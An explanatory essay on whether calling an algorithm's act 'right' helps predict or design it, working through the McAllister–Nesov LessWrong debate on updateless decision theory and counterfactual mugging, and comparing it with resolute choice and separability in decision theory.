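# Do normative labels such as "the right act" explain how a decision algorithm behaves?

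## What is being explained, and what would count as an explanation

A decision algorithm is a procedure that takes in observations and outputs an act. It doesn't need a mind, so even a household thermostat counts. Suppose the thermostat's whole program is to switch the heater on if the sensor reads below 19 degrees and off otherwise. The observation is the sensor reading, and the act is switching the heater on or off. When the sensor reads 17, the heater comes on.

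We can describe what a thermostat does on a cold morning in at least two ways. One is to give the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the algorithm gets from its input to its output. For example, the sensor reads 17, the program compares 17 with 19, and it closes the switch because 17 is smaller. Another is to apply a normative label, which describes an act or procedure as meeting some standard, such as saying that the room was cold and the thermostat did the right thing. Both descriptions may be true. The dispute is over whether the label helps anyone predict what the algorithm will do or build another one, or whether it only renames the mechanism.

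The dispute took this form in June 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the informal work on decision theory. Tyrrell McAllister proposed picturing a certain kind of agent as one that cares only whether its act is "right". Vladimir Nesov answered that the word adds nothing to our understanding of how such an agent decides. McAllister replied that he had meant it as a way to make sense of the agent's motives and did not claim it could guide prediction or design.

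A record of a system's inputs and outputs does not fully describe its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates this with a drug trial, which can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Similarly, two thermostats could behave alike in any room even if one compares numbers and the other looks up the current reading in a table with an entry for every reading from −30 to 50 degrees. Someone would have to open them to discover the difference.

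Philosophers of science disagree about how much of a system's inner workings a good explanation must include. Carl Craver holds that an explanation is deficient if it omits relevant detail. His example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. His critics reply that leaving detail out can make an explanation better. Michael Strevens, for example, thinks an explanation should include only what made a difference to the outcome, so an explanation of why a window broke should leave out influences that affected only the shape of the shards. The brevity of a normative label and its omission of the algorithm's steps therefore do not by themselves count against it.

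### Priors, posteriors and policies

Unlike the thermostat, the algorithms in the LessWrong dispute have to deal with uncertainty, and a few terms from probability describe how they do it.

A commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It rained on 30 of the past 100 mornings, so before she looks outside she gives rain a probability of 30 percent. This is her prior, the probability she holds before an observation. She also remembers that 24 of the 30 wet days and 14 of the 70 dry days began with dark clouds. Today she sees dark clouds. Of the 38 mornings that began that way, 24 turned wet, so her probability of rain rises to 24/38, or about 63 percent. This is her posterior, the probability she holds after taking the observation into account, and the change from 30 to 63 percent is called updating. If the sky had been clear, her probability would have fallen to 6/62, or about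 10 percent.

Suppose carrying the umbrella causes her 2 points of annoyance and getting soaked causes 10. An updating algorithm weights outcomes by their posterior probabilities when it picks an act. On a dark morning, going without the umbrella carries a 63 percent chance of a soaking, so the expected annoyance is 6.3 points. That is more than the certain 2 points from carrying it, so the algorithm outputs "carry". On a clear morning, the expected annoyance of going without is about 1 point, so it outputs "leave it".

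An updateless algorithm instead chooses a policy before it observes anything. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, so with two kinds of sky and two acts, the commuter has four policies. The algorithm scores each policy by the prior, which here covers every combination of sky and weather, and then follows the best one whatever it observes.

| Policy | Average cost per morning, by the prior |
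|---|---|
| Always carry | 2.00 |
| Never carry | 3.00 |
| Carry only under dark clouds | 1.36 |
| Carry only under a clear sky | 3.64 |

The policy with the lowest expected loss is to carry the umbrella only under dark clouds, and the updating algorithm does the same. An updateless algorithm also responds to the sky, because the policy it carries out depends on the sky. It is called "updateless" only because it never revises its probabilities after looking.

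Wei Dai, who set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), makes the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the first three balls are red, red and white, so the first four answers are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7. Updating would produce the same numbers, but no step in Dai's design explicitly updates.

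Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by the LessWrong contributors abramdemski and JoshuaFox, defines UDT's ideal agent as the one whose policy is best as judged by its prior beliefs. It contrasts UDT with the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, which pick the act that looks best according to posterior beliefs. In a technical note by McAllister (2011), the algorithm first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, which doesn't depend on any input. It then applies the mapping with the highest expected utility to the input it receives. As long as it remembers that mapping, it need not calculate expected utilities again.

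Updating and updateless algorithms agree in the umbrella case, but they can disagree when something in the world responds to the agent's whole policy. For instance, a predictor might act on what the agent would have done after a different observation. McAllister and Nesov were arguing about an agent in that position.

### What "why did it do that?" can ask

A person who asks why the heater came on may be asking any of three questions. The mechanism question is why the algorithm gave this output, and the answer is that it read the temperature, compared it with a threshold and switched the heater on. The design question is why the builder wrote the program that way. Perhaps the tenants complained at 17 degrees and the fuel bill was too high at 21, so she chose 19. The justification question is whether the output was a good one, which depends on whether there was reason to heat the room that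 morning.

Philosophers make similar distinctions about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an act, reasons that motivate the agent and reasons that explain what the agent did. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has betrayed him. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. No reason of this kind favours the killing, because she is faithful.

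In the entry's second example, the act is a good one. A tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. An observer who knows only that the tax was right does not know why she introduced it.

A thermostat doesn't act for reasons, so any question about motives is about its builder's motives. With more complex algorithms, it is much less clear whether to ask about the motives of the algorithm or its builder, and this causes some of the disagreement over whether "right" explains what an algorithm does.

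The three answers can easily be confused because they all begin with "because". "The heater came on because the room needed heating" sounds like an answer to the mechanism question, but it doesn't identify what caused the heater to come on. If the sensor is moved to a draughty windowsill, it may read 17 while the rest of the room is at 24, and the heater will come on even though the room needs no heat. If the switch jams in the "on" position during a cold spell, the room does need heat, but the heater is running because of the jam, and the comparison with 19 plays no part.

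"It came on to keep the tenants comfortable" answers the design question. If the tenants move out, the heater will keep starting at 18 degrees, since nothing in the program refers to tenants. The builder's reasons also don't settle the justification question. She may have had excellent reasons for writing a two-line program (it is cheap and rarely fails), but the heater will still waste fuel when someone opens every window to air the flat. Whether good reasons for writing a rule also justify each act the rule produces is an old question in ethics, which the thermostat example does not settle.

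Even for the same question, the answer depends on the alternatives being considered. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), building on work by Bas van Fraassen and others, notes that people usually understand "why this?" relative to a set of things that might have happened instead, and that this set depends partly on the asker's interests. If someone asks why the heater came on rather than staying off, the answer is that 17 is below the threshold of 19. If they ask why it came on today rather than yesterday, the answer is that somebody left the front door open overnight. The program is the same in both cases, but only the first answer needs to mention the threshold. A description that is useless to one asker may answer another's question, so the claim that the label "explains nothing" is incomplete without a question and a contrast.

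### Paying rent, and four tests

In the LessWrong exchange, Nesov appealed to a maxim well known on the site, that beliefs should "pay rent". The maxim comes from *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A belief pays rent when it leads the person who holds it to expect some experiences and not others. Yudkowsky gives the example of dropping a bowling ball from a roof beside a ticking clock. Someone who believes that gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres high can combine the two beliefs to predict a crash about five seconds later. If they let go when the second hand is on the 12, they expect to hear the crash when it is on the 1.

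Yudkowsky contrasts this with a professor who teaches that a novelist called Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional" because his books show "alienated resublimation". The professor can explain resublimation only as a mark of retropositional writing. A student can learn both words and pass the quiz, yet have no idea what to expect from the next novel. Yudkowsky thinks it is even better to ask what a belief rules out. If it rules out nothing, it was never connected to experience.

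Yudkowsky's maxim allows beliefs about things nobody senses directly, such as the atoms in a brick, provided that something observable follows from them. He was writing about people and their own experiences. Applied to a decision algorithm, the maxim concerns what an observer will expect the algorithm to do once she accepts a description of it. It is uncertain how widely the maxim applies. "The heater ought to be on" may be an evaluation rather than a forecast. If so, showing that it predicts nothing would leave open whether it is true.

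One way to test a description is to ask which behaviours, if any, it rules out, since these are its predictive content. "On below 19 degrees" rules out the heater being off at 17, whereas "it does the right thing" rules this out only for a listener who already knows what the right thing would be. Nesov complained that a speaker could apply the phrase to any algorithm.

A description can predict well and still miss what the behaviour depends on. Someone who has noticed that the heater starts at six every morning in January can predict when it will start tomorrow, but the same prediction will fail in July. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, holds that an explanation should also show how the outcome would change if the conditions behind it changed, and so answer what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. The two-line program meets this requirement because it shows that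 if the 19 were raised to 21, the heater would come on at 20.

Builders, by contrast, need to know what program to write. A description's design content is the help it gives them with this. "The heater runs for six hours on a typical winter day" is a real prediction, but a great many programs would fit it, so it has little design content. Dai's 2009 post shows how an accurate answer can fail to help builders. He imagines a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and asks how it should choose its output. He points out that "Run S" is no answer, because the question was what S should be.

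The last test is whether a description makes the behaviour easier to understand. A two-line program needs no help with this, but a long one may, and so may a short one whose output looks absurd. This is the hardest of the four tests to apply, partly because a description that helps one reader may not help another, and partly because people can easily feel they understand something when they don't. The student who can say "retropositional" presumably feels that she understands. Better evidence would be that she can now do something she couldn't do before, such as explain to a friend why the program produced an output that had baffled them both.

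## An updateless agent that pays $100 because it is "right"

The agent that McAllister and Nesov argued about faces a problem that Nesov had posed a year earlier in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega says that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knows that Omega is honest and can predict how anyone would answer a request, even one it never makes.

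Nesov rules out the usual reasons for paying. Paying changes nothing else in the world, and the agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains no reputation. The coin is deterministic, so an agent that believes in the many worlds of quantum mechanics can't suppose that half of its copies are collecting $10,000. If the agent had known about the deal in advance, it could have signed a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing, but it hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

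Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, compared with nothing for refusing. After tails, the agent loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. Nesov asks whether giving up the money for a benefit that would have come only if the coin had landed heads is an example of winning.

His readers disagreed. One asked the others to imagine the heads case, with Omega apologising and saying it would have given them $10,000 if its simulation of them had agreed to pay. This reader argued that anyone who heard that would wish to be the sort of person who pays. A sceptic answered that the two cases were no longer equally likely, because the coin had already landed and paying now could not get them the $10,000.

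An agent that runs UDT pays the $100 because, as abramdemski and JoshuaFox explain, it does what it would have committed itself to before observing anything about the world.

McAllister thought it easy to see why someone would build such an agent. Suppose the builder receives whatever the agent earns. When she writes the program, she knows that Omega might appear one day, and if it does, a program that pays will earn her more on average than one that refuses. The agent is harder to understand, because it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing for its $100. "What on earth could the UDT agent itself be thinking?" McAllister asked. He admitted that the question treats a program like a person, but he thought it worth asking if people were going to use UDT to work out how they ought to act.

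### Three readings of the agent

McAllister described three ways to imagine the agent's thinking, none of which changes what the algorithm computes.

On what we can call the equal-worlds reading, the agent regards every possible world as equally real. It acts in the heads world and the tails world at once, and accepts a loss of $100 in one for a gain of $10,000 in the other. McAllister thought, but was not sure, that this was roughly Wei Dai's view. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) lists a similar option, in which all possible worlds are real and a world's probability represents how much someone cares about it.

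On the concern reading, the agent thinks that only the tails world is actual, but it cares about the merely possible worlds as much as before. After paying, it is happy that Omega gave it $10,000 in a world that never came about.

McAllister wanted to develop a third view, the rightness reading. The agent again thinks that only one world is actual, and it cares about no other. Even in the actual world, it cares only about whether its act is "right". An act is right if it maximises a fixed act-evaluating function that the agent's builders gave it. The function still takes the heads world into account, but the agent treats this as a step in a calculation and no longer thinks that the heads world is possible. McAllister calls such an agent a deontologist, which in ethics means someone who judges acts by whether they conform to a duty or rule, and not only by their results. The agent is happy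 that it paid because paying was right.

One commenter doubted that the equal-worlds and concern readings differ. If the agent gives the worlds the same weights under both readings, "actual" looks like a tag that it attaches to one world and then ignores, and it has no reason to spend computing time finding out which world gets the tag.

The readings do differ when the uncertainty is mathematical. Another commenter pointed out that a UDT agent can go on weighing all ten possible values of some distant digit of pi after it has learned the true one. Nine of those "worlds" are impossible, so it would be odd to call them real. On the concern reading they don't have to be real, but the agent still cares about impossible things, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a later LessWrong post, asks why anyone should. The rightness reading has an advantage here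 because, on that reading, the nine false digits are only entries in a calculation.

### The formula and what it leaves out

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the agent a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which is a possible world. He also gives it a utility function U that scores a whole set of histories, one history for each world. McAllister's reading applies when U has this form:

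U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) = Σᵢ pr(Pᵢ) · uᵢ(Eᵢ)

Eᵢ is the history of world Pᵢ, meaning everything that happens in it. The function uᵢ scores that history on its own, and pr(Pᵢ) is the world's prior probability. Total utility is the sum of pr(Pᵢ) times uᵢ(Eᵢ) over all the worlds. The counterfactual mugging has two worlds, each with a probability of ½, so a policy of paying scores ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. Both probabilities of ½ stay the same after the coin lands because they are part of a function that the builders fixed beforehand. On the rightness reading, they are no longer the agent's beliefs about the coin.

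Dai's design allows utility functions that can't be written as a weighted sum. Suppose an agent only wants a cure for some disease to exist in at least one of two worlds. It gives a score of 1 to a cure in either world alone and also to a cure in both. A weighted sum would have to give cures in both worlds the total of their separate scores, which is 2.

Nesov's criticisms led McAllister to add a footnote conceding that his reading covered only UDT agents whose utility function takes the standard form. He also noted that, as far as he knew, Dai's explanation of what the probabilities of possible worlds mean covered only these agents. Nesov still objected that what McAllister had described was "not UDT, and not even a decision theory". McAllister replied that he had only been defining the utility function, not trying to restate all of UDT. Nesov then accepted the description and apologised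 for having seen mistakes where there were none.

Part of the confusion came from a second set of probabilities in UDT. McAllister's technical note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) includes a "mathematical intuition", a function that estimates how the worlds would run if the algorithm followed a given policy. In the mugging, the prior covers the coin and the mathematical intuition covers Omega's skill as a predictor. Omega need not be perfect. Paying comes out ahead if it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, since 1 percent of $10,000 is $100. The agent may have to study Omega closely to estimate this increase and so find out which act is "right".

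Whether paying is right also depends on the prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega and nothing to those that would have paid. Suppose a builder expects her agent to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33 percent. Two builders who disagree about p could therefore write UDT agents that give Omega opposite answers, and each agent would do what is right by its own function. Someone who knows only that an agent does the right thing in this sense cannot predict whether it will pay.

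### Could any agent be read this way?

Wei Dai wrote that he didn't understand the motivation for the rightness reading. It seemed to him that any possible agent could be interpreted as caring only about whether its act maximises the function built into it, so he asked how the reading helped in understanding UDT specifically.

McAllister first answered that he was offering a way to imagine what it might "feel like to be" a UDT agent, and that he didn't claim this helped anyone understand UDT as a decision theory. He then decided he had missed Dai's point and wrote a longer reply.

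An ordinary consequentialist chooses acts for their expected results, so an observer can explain its behaviour by what it thinks might happen in the actual world, how likely it thinks each result is and how much it values each one. McAllister argued that this kind of explanation fails for the UDT agent, which pays even though it knows it can't get the $10,000. An observer can instead explain the payment by what the agent's builders thought might happen.

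We could instead say that the agent cares about results in worlds that it knows are not actual. McAllister had no objection to this in principle, but he found it hard to think of such an agent as learning anything, since the heads world counts for just as much after the toss as before. On his reading, the agent learns that the coin landed tails and stops regarding the heads world as possible, but this doesn't change which act is right. The drawback is that rightness then depends on more than the results in the actual world, and the agent has no further justification for the extra factors. McAllister denied that this made the factors a black box, because the builders had chosen them for ordinary consequentialist reasons.

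McAllister does not dispute that any agent could be read as a deontologist, but replies that most agents don't need this reading because a more familiar one is available, whereas the UDT agent does need it. Whether an agent needs it depends on the situation as well as the agent. In the umbrella example, the updateless algorithm carries the umbrella exactly when the posterior favours doing so, so an observer could treat it as an ordinary consequentialist and always predict its behaviour correctly.

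A consequentialist reading may be possible even in a counterfactual mugging. *Disentangling four motivations* considers someone who suspects that Omega is simulating her to make its prediction. If she might be the simulation, paying could bring about a real gain of $10,000, which is an ordinary reason to pay. According to the post, this subtly violates the assumption that Omega is honest, since Omega has told her that the coin landed tails. McAllister's point still holds if the agent believes everything Omega says.

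His argument about learning is weaker. The agent on the concern reading also knows which world is actual, as his own description says, so it has learned how the coin landed but still cares about the alternative. People usually stop caring about a prize once they know they can't get it, and so does McAllister's agent. He claimed only that this was a more natural way to think of an agent that has beliefs.

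### Nesov's "opaque box"

Nesov objected to McAllister's definition of rightness, which said that the act-evaluating function is the essence of rightness for the agent. Nesov thought this was almost like saying that the agent runs its algorithm because running that algorithm is what rightness is. He complained that the definition put the whole agent in an "opaque box" and labelled the box "an officially approved way to compute", without helping anyone understand how the agent decides. He also couldn't see that the agent had the properties McAllister ascribed to it, "rightness" and "actual world".

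McAllister agreed that nobody needs those properties to predict what the agent will do. He said the properties belong to a stance, like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, and give people a narrative in which the agent's motivation makes sense. He also said that his view had a socket rather than a box, and that anyone who wanted a particular agent could plug in a list of worlds and a utility function.

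Nesov replied that calling the decision right "has no explanatory power" and gives no guidelines for designing decision algorithms. He appealed to the maxim that beliefs should pay rent by leading to expectations. McAllister answered that he wasn't trying to give design guidelines or writing for anyone who cared only about building an agent to "harvest utility". He added that a belief about which once-possible world is actual does lead to expectations. Nesov said he meant the observer's beliefs, which should help her anticipate the agent's design or behaviour.

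An agent that believes the coin landed tails can expect to be $100 poorer if it pays. But an observer who believes only that the agent does the right thing can't predict anything specific until she knows which worlds the agent considers and what its utility function is. If it considers two equally likely worlds and its utility function counts dollars, she can predict that it will pay. She could make the same prediction from those facts if nobody had called the payment "right".

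McAllister thus gives up any claim that the label helps to predict an agent's behavior or to design one, but he still claims that it makes a baffling act easier for people to understand. He also changed a word in his title, which now proposes viewing UDT agents as deontologists instead of saying that they are.

The discussion contains a little evidence that the reading helped someone. One commenter restated it in their own words, saying that the programmer gives a robot a set of rules, and the robot treats them as its judgement of what is right and follows them whatever the consequences. McAllister said that this was about right. He added that the natural next question was how a UDT agent differs from any other, and pointed to his reply to Dai, whose content the commenter had already guessed. The commenter had understood McAllister's view well enough to extend it, although this doesn't show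 that they could predict a UDT agent any better.

Another commenter pointed out that a UDT agent need not behave like a human deontologist, because its function may have nothing to do with rights, virtues or moral laws. McAllister answered that he found an agent with strange principles easier to understand than one that thinks all possible worlds are equally actual.

Comparing the agent to a deontologist can also mislead. In one variant posted under *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people, but would have revealed how to build a safe artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. A UDT agent whose utility function places enough value on that knowledge will commit the murders. Someone told only that the agent was a deontologist would probably expect it to refuse.

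A later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, also tries to make this kind of behaviour easier to accept without changing what the theory recommends. It suggests thinking of the behaviour as something like "cooperating with your past self", which is familiar to people from, for example, keeping a promise that has become inconvenient. "Right" in McAllister's sense refers only to the function, so it doesn't connect paying to any reason of that kind.

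This matters if UDT is supposed to guide people. *Disentangling four motivations* looks for "non-tautological grounds" that could move someone who wasn't born a UDT agent to act like one. One candidate is caring about counterfactual worlds for their own sake, as on the concern reading. Another is a general commitment to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to in advance. Both give someone hesitating over the $100 something to consider. Telling her that paying is right for any agent whose function favours it doesn't help her decide whether to be such an agent.

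### The true counterfactual mugging

McAllister thought his reading had the surprising consequence that nobody can truly mug a UDT agent. He took this sense of "truly" from Yudkowsky's "true" prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Yudkowsky replaced the usual years in prison with payoffs that clearly stand for everything the players care about. In a true counterfactual mugging, Omega would likewise ask the agent to give up utility itself and not just $100.

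According to McAllister, the agent cannot do this. It wants only to do the right thing, so whatever it chooses will maximise both its actual and its expected utility. It loses $100 in the original problem but gains from the encounter overall, and "it lives in the best of all possible worlds".

To check the argument, let F be the function that evaluates acts, and let v be the agent's satisfaction at having done right, which is 1 if its act maximises F and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm always outputs an act that maximises F, so v is always 1. This result follows from the definitions of v and the algorithm and doesn't depend on the coin or Omega. One commenter asked whether McAllister had defined the correct decision trivially.

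The definition still has some content, because McAllister's F is fixed before the agent acts and the agent can fall short of it. By contrast, a commenter on another LessWrong post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, shows how to turn almost any program into a utility maximiser by giving a utility of 1 to whatever act it will actually take and 0 to every other act, so that no act could be a mistake. Under F, if a memory fault changes "pay" to "refuse", the agent does the wrong thing and v is 0. The agent could also choose the wrong act without a fault. Dai describes his algorithm as an exhaustive search only for simplicity and expects a real one to use a cleverer method, which might sometimes miss the best act. The agent is guaranteed never to lose only if it maximises F perfectly, in which case it wins by definition.

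The argument also changes what counts as a loss. In McAllister's formula, the utility of the tails world still falls by 100 when the agent pays. If Omega asks for more of whatever that utility measures, the agent faces Nesov's original problem at higher stakes and may well pay. If Omega asks for v instead, no mugging is possible, because v is already as high as it can be and Omega has nothing to offer in return. The $100 is still gone, and if the agent's earnings belong to its builder, she loses it.

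Another commenter questioned whether the agent would be happy at all, arguing that the process that makes choices need not be connected to the process that evaluates outcomes. They imagined an agent that always takes the first option presented to it but reacts to outcomes as a human would. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. The imagined agent will take one box or both depending on which option comes first, but it will be happy if it gets the million.

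The agent that pays Omega would likewise be content after paying if its builder gave it feelings that respond to F, and would regret paying if she gave it feelings that respond to money. UDT specifies neither kind of feeling, and the agent hands over the $100 in both cases.

McAllister called the first-option agent "a great example" and said that perhaps he should have opened his post with something like it. If someone he cared about behaved that way, he would want to see them in a way that encouraged sympathy and let him use ordinary psychology to help. But he would probably first think of them as a normal person controlled by a parasite with a strange decision theory. A function that scores the first option 1 and every other option 0 would also let him see them as a deontologist satisfied with having done the right thing, but he did not suggest this.

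## An updating agent that refuses, and what separates the two

An updating agent that cares only about dollars keeps its $100 when Omega asks for it. We can see why by comparing the two agents' calculations, without asking how either agent feels.

The updateless algorithm scores both policies by the prior. Paying gets the 4,950 already worked out and refusing gets 0, so the agent pays.

The updating algorithm first replaces the prior with the posterior. Omega is honest and reports tails, so heads has probability 0 and tails has probability 1. Paying scores 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −100 and refusing still scores 0, so the agent refuses.

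According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay. abramdemski and JoshuaFox point out that these agents would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. Decision theorists call an agent dynamically inconsistent when it fails to carry out the plan it judged best at the start.

### Changing the payoffs

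We can't tell what each algorithm responds to from one payment and one refusal, so we vary the problem. Let X be the prize for heads and q the prior probability of heads that the builder wrote into the agent. The updateless agent scores paying at qX − 100(1 − q). The updating agent has seen tails, so it scores paying at −100 whatever X and q are.

| Problem | Updateless agent: score of saying yes | Updating agent: score of saying yes |
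|---|---|---|
| X = $10,000, q = 0.5 | 4,950, so it pays | −100, so it refuses |
| X = $300, q = 0.5 | 100, so it pays | −100, so it refuses |
| X = $60, q = 0.5 | −20, so it refuses | −100, so it refuses |
| X = $10,000, q = 0.005 | −49.50, so it refuses | −100, so it refuses |
| Reversed: on tails Omega offers the agent $100; on heads it would have taken $10,000 from any agent that would accept | −4,950, so it refuses | 100, so it accepts |

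When q is 0.5, the updateless agent pays only if X is more than $100. When q is 0.005, the $10,000 prize adds only $50 to the score and the $100 price subtracts $99.50. The agent therefore refuses, even though the prize is as large as in the original problem. The real coin may still be fair, since the agent uses the probability its builder gave it. In the reversed problem, the updateless agent turns down free money.

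The updating agent's score changes only in the reversed problem, where the payoff on tails changes. The two algorithms therefore differ in whether an act's score depends on payoffs in possibilities the agent has ruled out.

This also explains why the two algorithms agreed about the umbrella. On a dark morning, the updateless algorithm still counts the payoffs on clear mornings, but these don't depend on what the commuter does under dark clouds. They therefore cancel out when the algorithm compares two policies that differ only under dark clouds. That leaves the dark mornings, which have prior probabilities of 24 percent (wet) and 14 percent (dry). The posterior probabilities, 24/38 and 14/38, are in the same proportion, so both algorithms choose the same act. With Omega, the payoffs on heads don't cancel out, because they depend on what the agent does on tails.

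*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws the same distinction using diagrams that show an agent's decision rule as well as its decision. It finds that an agent needs two changes to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act. The agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it must stop conditioning on its observations.

Neither change alone makes an agent pay in the coin problem. An agent that compares policies but lowers the probability of heads to 0 after hearing Omega scores paying at −100, so it refuses. An agent that keeps heads at 0.5 but assumes that its act affects only the tails world scores paying at −50, so it also refuses. A builder who wants an agent that pays can therefore tell which two steps to change without being told that paying is "right".

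*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent that chooses policies before updating can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse. It concludes that the policy-choosing agent does better whenever the two disagree. This holds for averages over the prior, but in the world where the coin landed tails, the agent that refused has $100 more.

McAllister's word "deontologist" is also misleading about payoffs, because it suggests an agent that is indifferent to them. A person who repays a $100 debt on principle doesn't first check what she might have won on a coin toss, but the updateless agent stops paying when the prize falls from $300 to $60. The prize does help determine which act is right by the agent's function. In the coin problem, the updating agent is the one indifferent to the heads prize.

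### Separability and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers had been arguing about a similar difference for decades before Nesov invented his problem. They usually represent a series of decisions as a tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs.

The economist Peter Hammond defended a principle called consequentialism in this literature. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, define it as the principle that a choice depends only on what could happen later. An agent who follows it makes the same choice whenever the rest of the decision tree is the same, however she got there. This is narrower than the ethical view of the same name, since someone may care only about results but include results that are no longer possible.

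Hammond also wrote that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour, in a passage quoted in Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). An agent should therefore get the same results whether she chooses step by step or settles on a plan in advance. According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), given some technical assumptions, only agents who maximise expected utility can meet both requirements.

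The relevant property is separability, which *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* illustrates with a journey to work. Someone is deciding whether to cycle or take the train and doesn't know whether it will rain. If her preferences are separable, which option she prefers in the rain doesn't depend on what would happen if it stayed dry, so she can consider the two cases separately and then combine the results.

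Many people's preferences are not separable. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes a test that Howard Raiffa devised. Someone draws a ball at 9.00 from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, she gets a prize Q. If it is white, she chooses at 9.05 between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8.55, before the draw, she announces what she will choose if the ball is white.

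If Q is $1 million, many people would plan to take the certain million, because this guarantees them $1 million. If Q is nothing, they would plan to gamble, because a 10 percent overall chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. So their plan for a white ball depends on the prize for an orange one.

Suppose Q is nothing, the ball is white, and the chooser would prefer the certain million if someone simply offered her the two options. Lotito describes three ways she might behave:

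- A myopic chooser plans to gamble at 8.55, then takes the million at 9.05.
- A sophisticated chooser foresees at 8.55 that she will take the million, so she announces that from the start.
- A resolute chooser plans to gamble and does so at 9.05, although she would now prefer the million if she considered only what lay ahead.

McClennen proposed resolute choice as a way to keep such preferences without being dynamically inconsistent. Resolute choice violates separability even after the draw. If Q had been $1 million, the resolute chooser would have taken the certain million at 9.05, but when Q is nothing, she gambles. She knows in both cases that she can't win Q, yet her choice depends on it, much as the updateless agent's choice depends on X.

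Mark Machina defended similar behaviour in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). As Lotito explains, Machina held that a risk someone has already run is "borne", or used up, but still relevant to what she does next. In his best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy to give it to either, but thinks a coin toss is fairer. The coin lands heads, so Abigail should get the treat. Benjamin points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again.

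If only the future matters, Benjamin has a point, because his mother faces the same options as before the toss. She gives the treat to Abigail anyway, because Benjamin has already had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, discussing a similar case, note that a second toss would spoil the fairness of the first. If the mother tossed again after heads but not after tails, Benjamin's overall chance would be three-quarters and Abigail's one-quarter.

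We can describe a resolute chooser's method without calling anything fair or right. Wakker's (1997) *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* gives four steps: list every strategy in the tree, calculate the probabilities of each one's outcomes, choose the best set of probabilities, and follow the strategy that produces it throughout. Wakker says the critical implication is that the value of a real option depends on events that didn't happen.

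These steps are very close to the updateless algorithm, with two differences. A resolute chooser carries out a plan she made at the start, whereas Nesov's agent never had the chance to make one, so it carries out the plan it would have made.

The conflict between planning and acting also has a different source in each problem. In the urn problem it comes from the chooser's preferences, and would not arise for someone who maximises expected utility. In the coin problem it comes from Omega, who sets the payoff on one branch according to what the agent would do on another. Hammond's trees contain no such predictor. An updating agent refuses a deal that it would have welcomed before the toss even when its utility function has McAllister's standard form, which is separable because each world adds its own term to the total.

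To predict what a resolute chooser will do, an observer may need to know what options she would have had if events had gone differently. In one of Wakker's examples, a coin has landed, and she must choose between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Wakker scores her strategies with a standard formula for people who give extra weight to certainty. If she would have had the same two options on the other side of the coin, taking the $40 on both sides scores 25.7 and gambling on both scores 24.2, so she takes the $40. If she would have had only the gamble on the other side, taking the $40 here scores 23.9 and gambling scores 24.2, so she gambles. An updating agent with the same attitude to risk takes the $40 in both cases.

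Wakker calls resolute choice intractable because a decision now can depend on everything that might have happened but didn't. Machina suggested that people could ignore events from long ago once their influence had faded.

An observer who hears one of these choosers called "rational" can't predict what she will do without knowing whose standard the speaker has in mind. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice, but McClennen defended resolute choice. In the urn problem with Q at nothing, the sophisticated chooser takes the million and the resolute chooser gambles. Someone who knows a chooser's method and preferences can predict her choice without deciding which method is rational.

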